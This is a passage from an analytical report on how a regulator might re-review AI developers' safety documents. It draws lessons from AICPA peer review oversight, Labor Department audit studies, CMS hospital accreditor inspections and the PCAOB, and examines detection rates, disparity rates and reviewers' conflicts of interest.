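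At least one of the two re-reviewers should be human. Kim and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two humans did. Using two AI re-reviewers would therefore make ordinary disagreement look rarer than it is, and a human first reviewer would look worse by comparison.

Linking a shortfall to money takes a further comparison, because unpaid reviewers can also have selfish motives. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, 2025) mentions some who obstruct papers unfavourable to their own research. The regulator could check whether the same reviewer misses more faults in documents from developers who pay than in similar documents from those who don't. It could also compare the types of fault missed. A careless reviewer should miss minor and serious problems alike, whereas one who wants to keep a client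 has most reason to leave out objections that would delay a release.

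## Accountants who review each other, and the experts who re-read a sample

US accounting firms choose and pay the people who review their work. Since 2014, their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), has had experts re-read a sample of the work those reviewers checked. This is the closest existing model for re-reviewing AI safety documents. In the random samples, the first reviewers identified between 22 and 80 percent of the faulty work, depending on the year.

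### How the peer reviews work

About 17,700 firms take part in the AICPA's peer review programme, according to its *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025). Each firm is reviewed every three years, and about 800 people lead the roughly 6,700 reviews a year. The reviewer reads the papers from a sample of the firm's jobs for clients, such as audits, and judges whether the firm's quality controls work. A firm can pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. Between 2022 and 2024, 82 percent of the firms that had this full type of review passed. The programme doesn't cover audits of listed companies, which a separate board inspects.

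Some engagements, such as audits of government grants and employee benefit plans, carry more risk to the public. If a firm does this work, the reviewer must read at least one example. The AICPA calls these "must-select" engagements, and its experts re-read only this kind.

Reviewed firms have a lot at stake because state licensing boards require peer review. AICPA panels expelled 63 firms in 2024, according to papers in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2025). The grounds for expulsion include repeated poor reviews and failure to complete corrective work. A reviewer who reports serious faults can therefore badly harm the client who is paying for the review.

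The audit corresponds to the AI safety document, the peer review to the first review, and the expert's reading to the re-review.

### The Department of Labor takes its own sample

US law requires most employee benefit plans with more than 100 participants to have an independent audit. For the U.S. Department of Labor's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015), officials randomly sampled 400 of the 81,162 audits filed for 2011 and read the auditors' working papers. They divided the audit firms into six groups by how many plans each firm audited, sampled from each group separately, and weighted the results to represent all the audits.

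The Department estimated that 39 percent of the audits had major deficiencies, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 32 to 46 percent. The figure was 76 percent among firms that audited only one or two plans and 12 percent among the firms that audited the most plans.

The sample contained 234 deficient audits, and for 194 of them (83 percent) the firm had passed its peer review. The 2015 report understated this share because it divided by all the audits in each group and called the result a share of the deficient ones. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) repeated the exercise and gave the correct percentages. The Department sampled 307 audits for 2020 and estimated that 30 percent were deficient. The firm had passed its peer review in 96 of the 105 deficient cases, or 91 percent.

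These percentages exaggerate how much the peer reviewers missed. AICPA replied that a pass describes the whole firm, and that one bad audit in a minor part of its practice may not justify a lower rating. The Department thought the peer reviewer had probably read the same audit at firms with only one or two plan audits. But a peer review covers one year in three, so the reviewer may have read the same client's audit from a different year.

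The peer review ratings are also somewhat informative about audit quality. In the 2023 study, 33 percent of the audits by firms rated "pass" were deficient, compared with seven of the 10 audits by firms rated "pass with deficiencies." But 10 audits is a very small sample, and most of the firms with the lower rating did little benefit-plan work, which may explain the difference.

Comparing verdicts on individual audits is fairer. In reviews that AICPA's programme accepted in 2022, peer reviewers called 22 percent of benefit-plan audits faulty, compared with the Department's 30 percent. These rates are further apart than they look, because peer reviewers have to read at least one plan audit at every firm that does them, and their sample therefore contains many more small practices. The Department's rates for each size of practice imply that about 56 percent of audits would be deficient in a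 sample of one from each of the 4,300 firms.

Peer reviewers read more than one plan audit at some firms. Even if all the extra audits came from the largest and best firms, the expected figure would be about 44 percent, twice what the reviewers reported. The calculation is rough, and the Department may have defined a major deficiency more strictly than the reviewers did, although it discussed its criteria with AICPA staff beforehand.

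The Department earned nothing from the firms, but it had an interest in the result. It used the 2015 findings to ask Congress for the power to fine auditors and set audit standards. The AICPA was less alarmed and responded, according to the Journal of Accountancy, that none of the problems it had reviewed so far threatened any plan's viability.

After the 2015 study, the Department also gave AICPA the names of all 7,330 firms that audited benefit plans, and AICPA found that about 1,000 of them had not properly enrolled in a review programme. Re-reviewing a sample of peer reviews would not have revealed this, because these firms had no peer review to sample.

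### How an expert re-reads the same papers

AICPA's Peer Review Board approved what it calls enhanced oversight in 2014, the year before the Department published its study of the 2011 audits. It works as follows:

1. AICPA draws a random sample from all peer reviews that include a must-select engagement. It usually adds a risk-based sample, using criteria set by its Oversight Task Force.
2. The peer reviewer finishes the review and submits the report and working papers to the local body that administers the programme, usually a state accounting society. Only then does AICPA tell the reviewer and the firm that it has selected them.
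3. An expert in that type of engagement reads the same financial statements and audit papers that the peer reviewer read, and compares conclusions. The expert reports any material fault that the peer reviewer missed and that makes the engagement faulty.
4. The task force checks the expert's draft for consistency and confirms that the faults are material.
5. The peer reviewer may reply in writing, agree or disagree, and propose further work.
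6. The local committee considers the expert's report and the reply before it accepts the peer review. The firm's rating may fall as a result.
7. The committee gives the peer reviewer formal feedback. If it doesn't, the task force can.

The late notice helps because reviewers can't take extra care over the reviews that AICPA will check. A rule from 2021 weakens this effect slightly. AICPA now generally selects each reviewer no more than once a year, so someone it picks in March can expect not to be picked again until January.

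The feedback in the last step depends on why the reviewer missed the fault. A reviewer who knows the subject receives a "performance finding", and one who lacks the necessary knowledge receives a "performance deficiency". A pattern of findings, or more than one deficiency, leads to a formal letter. These categories roughly separate carelessness from lack of skill. But the AICPA has no category for a reviewer who saw the fault and kept quiet to please the client, and such a reviewer would probably receive only a performance finding, the milder of the two.

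The faults that peer reviewers missed were often basic. In some benefit-plan audits, the auditor had found that the employer paid in workers' contributions late, but the required schedule of late payments was missing. In some audits of government grants, the auditor had not tested whether the client followed the rules that mattered most. In other cases, documentation was missing. This can be serious, because a reader cannot tell whether the auditor did the work, but it doesn't show that the accounts were wrong.

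### Have peer reviewers improved?

The table combines figures from AICPA with the 2014 results from AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2024). The risk-based results are AICPA's combined totals minus the random sample.

| Year | Engagements re-read at random | Faulty, according to the expert | Peer reviewer had identified | 95% confidence interval | Risk-based sample: identified, out of faulty |
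|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 74 | 32 | 7 (22%) | 11–39% | 0 of 8 |
| 2015 | 85 | 47 | 26 (55%) | 41–69% | 16 of 57 |
| 2016 | 41 | 18 | 9 (50%) | 29–71% | 9 of 20 |
| 2017 | 54 | 21 | 13 (62%) | 41–79% | 14 of 22 |
| 2018 | 95 | 47 | 33 (70%) | 56–81% | 35 of 61 |
| 2019 | 77 | 44 | 35 (80%) | 66–89% | 2 of 2 |
| 2021 | none | – | – | – | 7 of 14 |
| 2022 | 81 | 36 | 26 (72%) | 56–84% | 2 of 9 |
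| 2023 | 62 | 23 | 12 (52%) | 33–71% | none faulty |
| 2024 (76% complete) | 53 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 39–81% | 2 of 4 |

The AICPA suspended the re-reviews in 2020 because of the pandemic. It published another report, the *2025 Annual Report on Oversight*, in May 2026.

In 2024 the AICPA claimed "significant improvements in peer reviewer performance". A year later it dropped the 2014 results from its tables and claimed only "improvements". The 2014 results matter because the detection rate rose from 22 percent that year to 55 percent in 2015, far more than chance would easily explain.

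The trend since 2015 is less clear. The yearly samples are small, so it helps to pool them. Peer reviewers identified 56 percent of the faulty engagements in 2015–2017, 75 percent in 2018–2019 and 64 percent in 2022–2024. The rise to 2018–2019 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the latest rate is only eight percentage points above the 2015–2017 rate, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from a fall of seven points to a rise of 23. Peer reviewers have clearly improved since 2014, but there is no good evidence of a lasting improvement since 2015.

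A rule change also complicates the 2019 result. From October 2018, AICPA told peer reviewers to treat an engagement as faulty if the auditor had not properly assessed the risk of errors in the accounts. In the 2019 random sample, 15 of the 44 faulty engagements were faulty for this reason alone. If peer reviewers caught all 15, perhaps because AICPA had just drawn attention to the problem, they caught only 20 of the other 29, or 69 percent, about the same as in 2018.

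The 2024 figure may still change, as the 2023 figure did. When AICPA first published results for 2023, with the sample 80 percent complete, peer reviewers had identified 10 of 17 faulty engagements, or 59 percent. The remaining re-reviews found six more faulty engagements, of which peer reviewers had identified two, and the rate fell to 52 percent.

AICPA also says that better reviewing has improved audits. Peer reviewers reported fewer faulty audits, down from 23 percent in 2022 to 19 percent in 2023. But their detection rate in the random sample fell from 72 to 52 percent over the same period, so they may simply have missed more faulty audits.

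The U.S. Department of Labor's studies do not settle the matter either. The estimated share of deficient audits fell from 39 percent in 2011 to 30 percent in 2020, but much of the work also moved to firms that audit many plans and make fewer mistakes. If firms in each size group had kept their 2011 deficiency rates, this shift alone would have lowered the overall figure to about 31 percent. The Department does credit enhanced oversight with improving peer reviewers' knowledge of benefit plans.

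### Random and risk-based samples

Across all years, the experts found faults in 46 percent of the randomly chosen engagements and 49 percent of the risk-based ones, so AICPA's risk criteria were not much better than chance at picking out faulty audits. The criteria seem to have been better at picking out weak peer reviews, since peer reviewers had identified 60 percent of the faulty engagements in the random samples but only 44 percent in the risk-based ones.

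Combining the random and risk-based samples makes the improvement look larger. In the AICPA's combined figures, the detection rate doubled from 40 percent in 2015 to 80 percent in 2019. But more than half of the 2015 engagements were risk-based, compared with two out of 79 in 2019. In the random samples alone, the rate rose from 55 to 80 percent. A regulator that re-reviews AI safety documents could make its reviewers appear to improve just by choosing fewer suspicious cases each year.

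### What the detection rate leaves out

The experts come from the same profession as the people they check. Many sit or have sat on AICPA committees, and others work at firms that do a lot of must-select work. They found faults in nearly half of the random sample, so they are not obviously lenient. But they can miss the same faults as the peer reviewers, as the 2018 rule change showed. Before the change, AICPA says, neither group treated poor risk assessment as enough to make an engagement faulty. Under the old practice, both would have passed those 15 engagements from 2019, and the detection rate would not have revealed the problem.

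The expert's report covers only what the peer reviewer missed. AICPA's results do not show how often a peer reviewer called an engagement faulty when the expert thought it was sound, so a reviewer who called every engagement faulty would score 100 percent. The results also do not count the individual faults each person found, which a capture-recapture estimate would need. A peer reviewer who found one of five serious faults, and therefore called the engagement faulty, gets the same credit in the table as one who found all five, though AICPA may still give the reviewer who missed four critical feedback.

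Peer reviewers' disparity rate, calculated as Medicare does with all the re-read engagements as the denominator, was about the same in 2019 (12 percent) and 2024 (11 percent), even though their detection rate was much higher in 2019. The experts found fewer faulty engagements in 2024, so there were fewer for peer reviewers to miss.

Each expert reads one engagement per firm and does not look further, even after finding serious problems. This is enough to estimate how often peer reviewers miss a faulty engagement, but it provides little evidence about whether they gave the firm the right overall rating, or about any particular reviewer. About 800 people lead reviews and the 2024 sample has 75 re-reviews so far, so an average reviewer might go a decade between checks.

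AICPA's published procedure does not include a second expert who reads the same papers independently, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is ordinary disagreement between experts. Two experts should agree more often than the NeurIPS committees did, because accounting standards are more specific than a machine learning conference's criteria for a good paper. AICPA could check this by having two experts independently review the same 20 engagements each year.

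### An institute that grades its own programme

AICPA writes the peer review standards, appoints the Oversight Task Force and publishes the results. The task force concluded that the oversight programme had met its objectives in 2023, even though peer reviewers missed almost half of the faulty engagements in that year's random sample. One objective was to provide reasonable assurance that reviewers follow the standards, but AICPA did not set a detection rate below which the programme would count as failing. A programme for AI safety documents should set such a threshold before the first results arrive.

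AICPA publishes unflattering numbers every year, in enough detail for outsiders to challenge its conclusions. In 2024 its observers also examined 199 peer reviews awaiting approval by local committees, and their comments delayed 19 of them. The local bodies must re-check at least 2 percent of reviews themselves. Pennsylvania's institute reported problems in seven of its 12 checks that year, but it chose some cases because they looked risky, so the result is not representative of all its reviews.

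State officials provide some outside scrutiny, but their access is limited. California's Peer Review Oversight Committee attends the meetings at which local committees accept reviews, and visits the body that administers them. In August 2025 a New York official wrote that the state could no longer get information on firms' status from AICPA or from the Pennsylvania institute, which runs the programme for New York. AICPA's list of faults at local bodies includes one body letting a state board employee see confidential information during a visit.

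The AICPA used to inspect the local bodies about every other year, but it now plans to do so every three years, with extra visits where it sees more risk, according to minutes in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026).

AICPA's draft strategy for 2027–2030, included in the same papers, warns of a shortage of reviewers. Nearly half of those who do the most reviews are over 60, and many plan to retire within five years. AICPA lists "oversight pressure" among the things that might drive others away. Reviewers who leave are hard to replace, so AICPA has a reason to be lenient with weak ones.

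## Medicare's repeat inspections of accredited hospitals

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, used to send state inspectors to a sample of hospitals that private inspectors had just examined. Unlike AICPA's experts, who only re-read the audit papers, these inspectors repeated the whole inspection at the hospital. In fiscal year 2019, they found serious deficiencies at 48 of 99 hospitals, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). At 42 of those 48, the private inspectors had missed at least one serious deficiency.

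CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 and has decided not to resume them. Under its rule *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), which takes effect in June 2027, observers will instead accompany the private inspectors.

### How private inspectors stand in for the government

A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. State agencies inspect hospitals against these conditions, but a hospital can instead use a CMS-approved private accreditor. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS "deems" it to have met the conditions, and the state does no routine inspections.

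Nine accreditors have this approval, and they inspect more than 9,000 hospitals, clinics and other facilities a year, according to a fact sheet from CMS (2026). The largest, the Joint Commission, accounted for 83 percent of hospital accreditations in fiscal 2021.

The hospital chooses the accreditor, pays its fee and can move to a competitor, much as an accounting firm chooses and pays its peer reviewer. An accreditor must reinspect a hospital at least every three years, so a hospital that stays with it provides steady income. CMS also notes that most accreditors' board members have ties to facilities that the accreditor inspects, often as chief executive or president.

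### The repeat inspection and the disparity rate

CMS chose the sample from the accreditors' monthly schedules, taking into account each accreditor's size and each state's budget. A state team fully inspected each sampled hospital within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. If the team found a serious deficiency, CMS withdrew the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until it fixed the problem. The repeat inspections thus tested the accreditor and also protected patients directly.

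A deficiency was serious if it substantially limited the facility's ability to give adequate care or harmed patients' health and safety. CMS compared the state's serious findings with everything the accreditor had reported and calculated the disparity rate:

disparity rate = facilities where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all facilities re-inspected

Section 488.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives an example of how to calculate the disparity rate. State inspectors visit 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at 22 of those 60, so the disparity rate is (60 − 22) ÷ 200, or 19 percent.

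### What the disparity rate hides

The table gives the results for fiscal 2019, the last full year of repeat inspections. The last column, calculated from CMS's counts, shows the accreditors' misses as a share of the facilities where the state found something serious.

| Type of facility | Re-inspected | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Share of faulty facilities with a miss |
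|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| All | 315 | 107 | 93 | 30% | 87% |

Accreditors of home health agencies, which send nurses and other carers to patients' homes, appear to have done five times better than accreditors of hospitals. But 42 out of 48 and 7 out of 8 are the same fraction. The disparity rate is the share of facilities with serious deficiencies multiplied by the share of those that the accreditor got wrong:

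- Hospitals: 48% × 88% = 42%
- Home health agencies: 10% × 88% = 8%

The whole difference comes from how often the state found serious deficiencies. It found them at only 8 of the 84 home health agencies, so an accreditor that did no inspections would have had a disparity rate of just 10 percent for those agencies.

The hospices are an even clearer case. Their disparity rate was 19 percent, the same as in the regulation's example. But the hospice accreditors caught the problems at none of the six faulty hospices, while the accreditor in the example caught them at 22 of 60 faulty facilities.

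Changes in the rate over time are just as hard to interpret here as they were for AICPA's peer reviewers. The rate for home health agencies fell by 11 percentage points between fiscal 2018 and 2019, perhaps only because the state found fewer agencies with serious deficiencies.

The accreditors' detection rates are also uncertain because the samples are small. They succeeded in 1 of 8 cases for home health agencies, so their true detection rate there could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 53 percent. For hospitals, they succeeded in 6 of 48, which gives a range of roughly 5 to 25 percent.

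### One missed deficiency counts as a failure

The 13 percent detection rate for hospitals is not directly comparable with the 22 to 80 percent for AICPA's peer reviewers, because CMS scored its accreditors much more strictly. Under CMS's "all-or-nothing rule", the accreditor had to match every serious deficiency that the state found. An accreditor that found four out of five got no credit, whereas an AICPA reviewer could get credit for finding just one.

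This matters most for facilities with many problems. Suppose an accreditor has an 80 percent chance of catching each serious deficiency, independently of the others. At a hospital with five, its chance of catching them all is 33 percent (0.8⁵). In early fiscal 2020 the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 100 percent for psychiatric hospitals, even though it had reported some of the same problems as the state at each of the five hospitals in the sample.

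CMS scored leniently on severity, counting a match even if the accreditor had graded the deficiency as minor. An accreditor that wants to keep a client can therefore report a serious problem as minor without raising its disparity rate. The grade matters because an accreditor must turn away a new applicant with a serious deficiency. CMS has found accreditors grading deficiencies too low, and its staff can raise the grade when they read the reports on new applicants. A re-review of AI safety documents should record whether the first reviewer missed an objection or played it down, because a conflict of interest may be more likely to make a reviewer play down an objection than miss it.

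### What can change in 60 days

CMS assumed that any serious deficiency the state found had already been there when the accreditor visited. Most commenters on this part of the 2026 rule wanted CMS to phase out or abandon the repeat inspections, partly because they doubted this assumption. They argued that two inspections at different times cannot show how well the accreditor worked, since the hospital may have changed in between.

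New problems make the accreditor look worse than it is. Repairs can too, because they lower its apparent detection rate. Suppose that 60 out of 100 hospitals have one serious deficiency each, and the accreditor finds 30 of them. Twenty of those 30 hospitals fix the problem before the state arrives. The state then finds 40 faulty hospitals, of which the accreditor had caught 10, so its detection rate appears to be 25 percent when it was really 50 percent. The disparity rate is 30 percent with or without the repairs, because they don't change the number of misses or inspections. This gives the disparity rate one advantage over the detection rate when the thing under review can change. A saved copy of a safety document doesn't change between reviews, so the problem doesn't arise.

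Some accreditors also gave facilities advance notice of inspections or let them rule out certain dates, according to a CMS memo to state agencies (CMS, 2026). If a hospital tidies up for the accreditor and relaxes afterwards, the two inspections will have different results, though the accreditor is partly to blame for the difference.

### Fire safety and building faults

Problems with the physical environment, including fire safety, have historically been the main source of serious deficiencies at most types of facility. Home health agencies do not have to meet a physical environment condition because they treat patients at home, and CMS gives this as the main reason for their low disparity rate.

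It would be wrong to conclude that accreditors were good at checking medical care and bad only at checking buildings. CMS calculated separate disparity rates for the Joint Commission's hospitals:

| | Fiscal 2019 (88 hospitals) | October 2019 to March 2020 (26 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 31% | 8% |
| Physical environment | 23% | 35% |
| Overall | 42% | 38% |

An accreditor can miss both kinds of problem at the same hospital, so the two categories overlap. In fiscal 2019 the Joint Commission missed a problem unrelated to the building at nearly a third of its hospitals. The figure fell to 8 percent the following year, but that may be chance, because 8 percent of 26 hospitals is only two.

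Building faults are also the best evidence against the accreditors' objection about timing. A hospital can become short of nurses in a few weeks, but a wall that doesn't hold back smoke probably had the same fault two months earlier.

### Small samples and imperfect state inspectors

The 99 repeat inspections covered 3 percent of accredited hospitals, and repeat inspections of hospices covered 1 percent. CMS published rates only for accreditors with at least five repeat inspections of a given type, but five is still very few. In early fiscal 2020, the accreditor DNV had a hospital disparity rate of 67 percent, against 38 percent for the Joint Commission. DNV's rate was based on nine hospitals, and with misses at two fewer hospitals it would have been 44 percent.

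A smaller random sample makes the disparity rate less reliable but doesn't tend to raise it, because the sample would normally contain fewer misses too. CMS says that small samples may also push disparity rates up, and compares 12 misses in 77 inspections (16 percent) with 12 misses in 38 (32 percent). The rate doubles in this example only because CMS halves the number of inspections and keeps the number of misses the same. When the pandemic cut the total from 315 inspections to 143, the overall disparity rate barely changed, going from 30 to 28 percent.

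The state inspectors were also imperfect. One commenter on the 2026 rule said that states were inconsistent with one another and that CMS should address this first. The published comparisons include only one state inspection per hospital, so they don't show how often two state teams would have disagreed. They also leave out serious deficiencies that only the accreditor found, so they don't show what the state teams missed.

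Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because federal law stops CMS from publishing accreditors' inspection reports, except reports on home health agencies and hospices and reports related to enforcement action.

The disparity rates also do not show whether accreditors' mistakes hurt patients, because they cover deficiencies, not deaths, infections or injuries. CMS says its oversight rests on a "presumption" that better inspections will improve patients' health and safety. That is plausible, particularly for the most dangerous deficiencies, but a hospital with poor surgeons could still pass every inspection.

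These problems mean that the accreditors' true detection rate was probably higher than 13 percent, though nobody can say by how much. But new faults and strict scoring are unlikely to explain all the misses at 42 of 99 hospitals, especially since so many of the misses involved the building.

### Observers instead of repeat inspections

Between June 2018 and August 2019, CMS tested a different method, in which state inspectors observed accreditors during 30 inspections in 17 states. CMS resumed the pilot in October 2023 with a national contractor supplying the observers.

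In 2024 CMS proposed to use both observation and repeat inspections. The two would have complemented each other, because an accreditor might follow every step correctly and still miss the faults, or find the faults despite a sloppy process. The final rule keeps only observation. CMS gives three main reasons:

1. Hospitals no longer have to go through two full inspections within 60 days.
2. Observers see the accreditor's work as it happens, so changes at the hospital can't distort the result.
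3. Accreditors, state agencies and hospitals all said that they preferred observation.

The first reason is sound. The third is weaker than it looks, because hospitals and accreditors both have an interest in avoiding repeat inspections. A hospital could lose its deemed status after one, and its accreditor could get an embarrassing score. CMS calls observation the most effective way to measure accreditors' performance, but it reports no test that used both methods on the same inspections.

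Observation does have a strength that repeat inspections lack, which is that it can show why an accreditor misses things. CMS staff and observers saw inspectors:

- spend so long in meetings with the hospital's managers that they had too little time to watch care or interview people
- accept a spoken assurance as proof that the hospital met a requirement
- interview patients where others could hear
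- stick to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation.

In one case, the accreditor's inspectors noticed that nurses weren't properly recording who had handled narcotics, but they didn't read the pharmacy's policies or interview its staff. A repeat inspection might have shown that the accreditor had missed a problem in the pharmacy, but not that its inspectors had seen a clue and failed to follow it up.

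### The new rate measures coverage

The rule replaces the old disparity rate with a "process disparity rate". Observers count how many of Medicare's conditions the accreditor should examine and how many it actually does:

process disparity rate = (expected − observed) ÷ expected

If the accreditor should have made 100 checks and the observers saw 75, the rate is (100 − 75) ÷ 100, or 25 percent. CMS will average the rates across all observed inspections in each of an accreditor's programmes.

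This measures only whether the inspectors examined every condition, so an inspector who examined them all and missed every fault would get a perfect score of 0 percent. The equivalent for an AI safety document would be to check that the reviewer had commented on every section.

CMS could fix this without returning to repeat inspections. The observers are trained to apply the same standards, so they could write down the serious deficiencies they notice before hearing the accreditor's conclusions. The Joint Commission still describes the disparity rate as the share of inspections in which the accreditor fails to report serious deficiencies that the contractor's observers identify. CMS could publish that figure alongside the process rate to preserve some of the information the old measure could provide. The figure would not be fully independent, because the observers follow the accreditor and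 are less likely to notice problems in places it never visits.

One accreditor complained that observers in the pilot marked it down for not using methods they personally preferred. CMS agreed that personal preference shouldn't affect the ratings, and lets accreditors ask for another review. A repeat inspection is less open to this complaint because the state team never sees how the accreditor worked.

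### Do inspectors work differently when someone is watching?

CMS originally worried that accreditors would send their best teams to the inspections it observed. Accreditors could have done this in the pilot, because they knew in advance which inspections those were. CMS says they didn't, and its evidence is that it rarely saw the same inspectors twice.

That is some evidence that accreditors did not rely on a few star teams, although a large accreditor might have plenty of good inspectors to send. It does not address the more ordinary worry that the same inspectors take more care when a government observer is present. An inspector who would normally accept a manager's word may ask for the document instead. The faults that observers saw in the pilot are especially worrying, since accreditors presumably do no better when they are alone. A good score is harder to interpret because the observer's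 presence may have raised it.

The Joint Commission's psychiatric hospital programme shows how much the two methods' results might differ. State inspectors found serious deficiencies that the programme had missed at 14 of the 25 psychiatric hospitals they re-inspected in fiscal 2019 and 2020. In fiscal 2022 CMS reviewed the programme to decide whether to renew its approval, and observed one inspection as part of the review. It found only minimal areas of concern, which the Joint Commission corrected. The difference is large, though the programme may have improved in the meantime and CMS observed only one inspection.

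Observers can also change the inspection deliberately. CMS lists their ability to suggest improvements on the spot as an advantage. This is good for the hospital's patients, but it makes the final result partly the observer's work. To measure how well the accreditor does alone, the observer would have to stay quiet unless patients were in danger.

The rule requires observed inspections to be unannounced to the accreditor as well as the hospital, but CMS admits it may not always enforce this. The two teams need to arrive together, and in the pilot, accreditors often changed or cancelled inspections a day or two beforehand, so the contractor had to rebook flights and hotels. Even when the observer comes unannounced, the accreditor's inspectors know from the start that they are being observed, whereas AICPA doesn't tell peer reviewers that it has selected their work until they have finished.

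An accreditor that scores badly will have to send CMS a correction plan within 10 business days, and CMS will publish the plan once it is acceptable. One commenter objected that this would expose accreditors to lawsuits and might drive away clients. CMS replied that hospitals should be able to consider an accreditor's performance when choosing one. But a hospital that wants an easy inspection could use this information to find a lenient accreditor.

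At the rule's launch, the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, asked "who watches the watchmen?" and answered that CMS does (CMS, 2026). From March 2020 to October 2023, however, CMS checked accreditors much less than before. The repeat inspections and the observation pilot had both stopped, although CMS still reviewed accreditors when they applied to renew their approval.

### Selling advice to the hospitals they inspect

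Some accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they accredit. A typical service is a mock inspection, after which the consultants report what the hospital needs to fix. A Wall Street Journal article in September 2017 drew attention to this conflict of interest, and CMS began an investigation.

CMS asked for comments in 2018 and received 128. About half of the commenters, mostly accreditors and facilities that used their consulting, saw no conflict of interest. They said that accreditors understood the rules better than anyone and kept accreditation and consulting separate. The other half, which included patient advocates, associations of healthcare providers and one accreditor, disagreed.

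Critics pointed out that this conflict of interest could lead an accreditor to overlook problems at a client hospital so that its consulting looks effective, or to exaggerate them in order to sell more. The disparity rate counts only missed problems, so it would do little to expose inspectors who are too harsh for commercial reasons.

From June 16, 2027, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility:

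- before the facility's first inspection
- in the 12 months before its next accreditation inspection
- in response to a complaint about the facility.

Hospitals can still hire independent consultants at any time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. The rule also bars accreditors' owners and staff from taking part in inspections of facilities where they or their immediate family have an interest. CMS had recently found two cases in which an inspector worked for a facility that the accreditor was accrediting.

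These limits remove the most obvious problem, an accreditor coaching a hospital just before inspecting it. But accreditation usually lasts three years, so an accreditor can still sell a hospital advice for the first two years and inspect it in the third, when it would have as much reason as before to keep that client happy.

CMS did not show that accreditors inspected consulting clients more leniently. In 2018 it called a link between consulting and preferential treatment a "hypothesis" and asked for evidence for or against it. CMS could have used repeat inspections to compare the share of serious deficiencies that accreditors missed at hospitals that bought consulting with the share they missed at similar hospitals that didn't. It would have had to count deficiencies rather than hospitals, because accreditors missed at least one at almost every hospital that had any. The same comparison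 could have shown after 2027 whether the new limits were working, but CMS will no longer have the repeat inspections it would need.

The rule doesn't remove the larger conflict of interest, because hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors. Researchers in Gujarat tested this kind of arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors.

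## From peer review to government inspection of large audit firms

Until 2002, the largest US accounting firms reviewed one another's audits of listed companies. Congress then gave this work to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some people want to copy for AI. The new inspectors were more independent than the old reviewers, but it is harder to say whether they were better at finding faults, because researchers never had both groups review the same audits.

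### Deloitte reviews Arthur Andersen

Firms that audited listed companies belonged to a special section of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and another accounting firm reviewed each member every three years. The five biggest firms reviewed one another, so each knew that a competitor would soon review its work.

In late 2001 the energy trader Enron went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $1 million a week from Enron in audit and consulting fees the year before, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). Deloitte, which was carrying out Andersen's peer review, extended the review to Andersen's Houston office. Deloitte examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported.

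Deloitte gave Andersen a clean overall opinion despite finding faults. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists poor documentation on some audits, weak communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. The opinion wasn't necessarily wrong, since a firm can have decent controls and still do one disastrous audit, but it was not much use to anyone trying to judge the Enron audit.

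The Wall Street Journal reported that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had already found what they considered major mistakes in peer reviews of the Big Five audit firms. The final assessments often ignored these mistakes, according to a summary of the story by CNNMoney (2002).

The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw these peer reviews, voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself and closed on May 1, according to its *Annual Report* (2002). That summer, after the telecoms company WorldCom had also collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. Former SEC commissioner Lizárraga says in *Integrity And Transparency In Financial Reporting* that the law targeted a "self-policing system" full of conflicts of interest.

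### How a PCAOB inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. An audit is itself a review of a company's accounts, so a PCAOB inspection is a kind of re-review. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the main steps:

1. Inspectors choose completed audits, mostly because they look risky and partly at random. The firm has no say in the choice.
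2. They choose parts of each audit, usually the most complex or error-prone, then read the working papers and interview the auditors.
3. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and may read more papers. If they still suspect one, they describe it in writing and the firm can reply.
4. The PCAOB decides whether the fault belongs in its report.

Part I.A of the report covers the most serious findings, audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, and Part I.C covers breaches of the independence rules, such as an auditor owning shares in a client.

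A Part I.A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is fairly reassuring, but some errors may remain undiscovered because inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, not the company's books.

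The public report does not name the companies. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In October 2011, Deloitte became the first Big Four firm to have such criticisms published, and they came from a 2007 inspection, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011).

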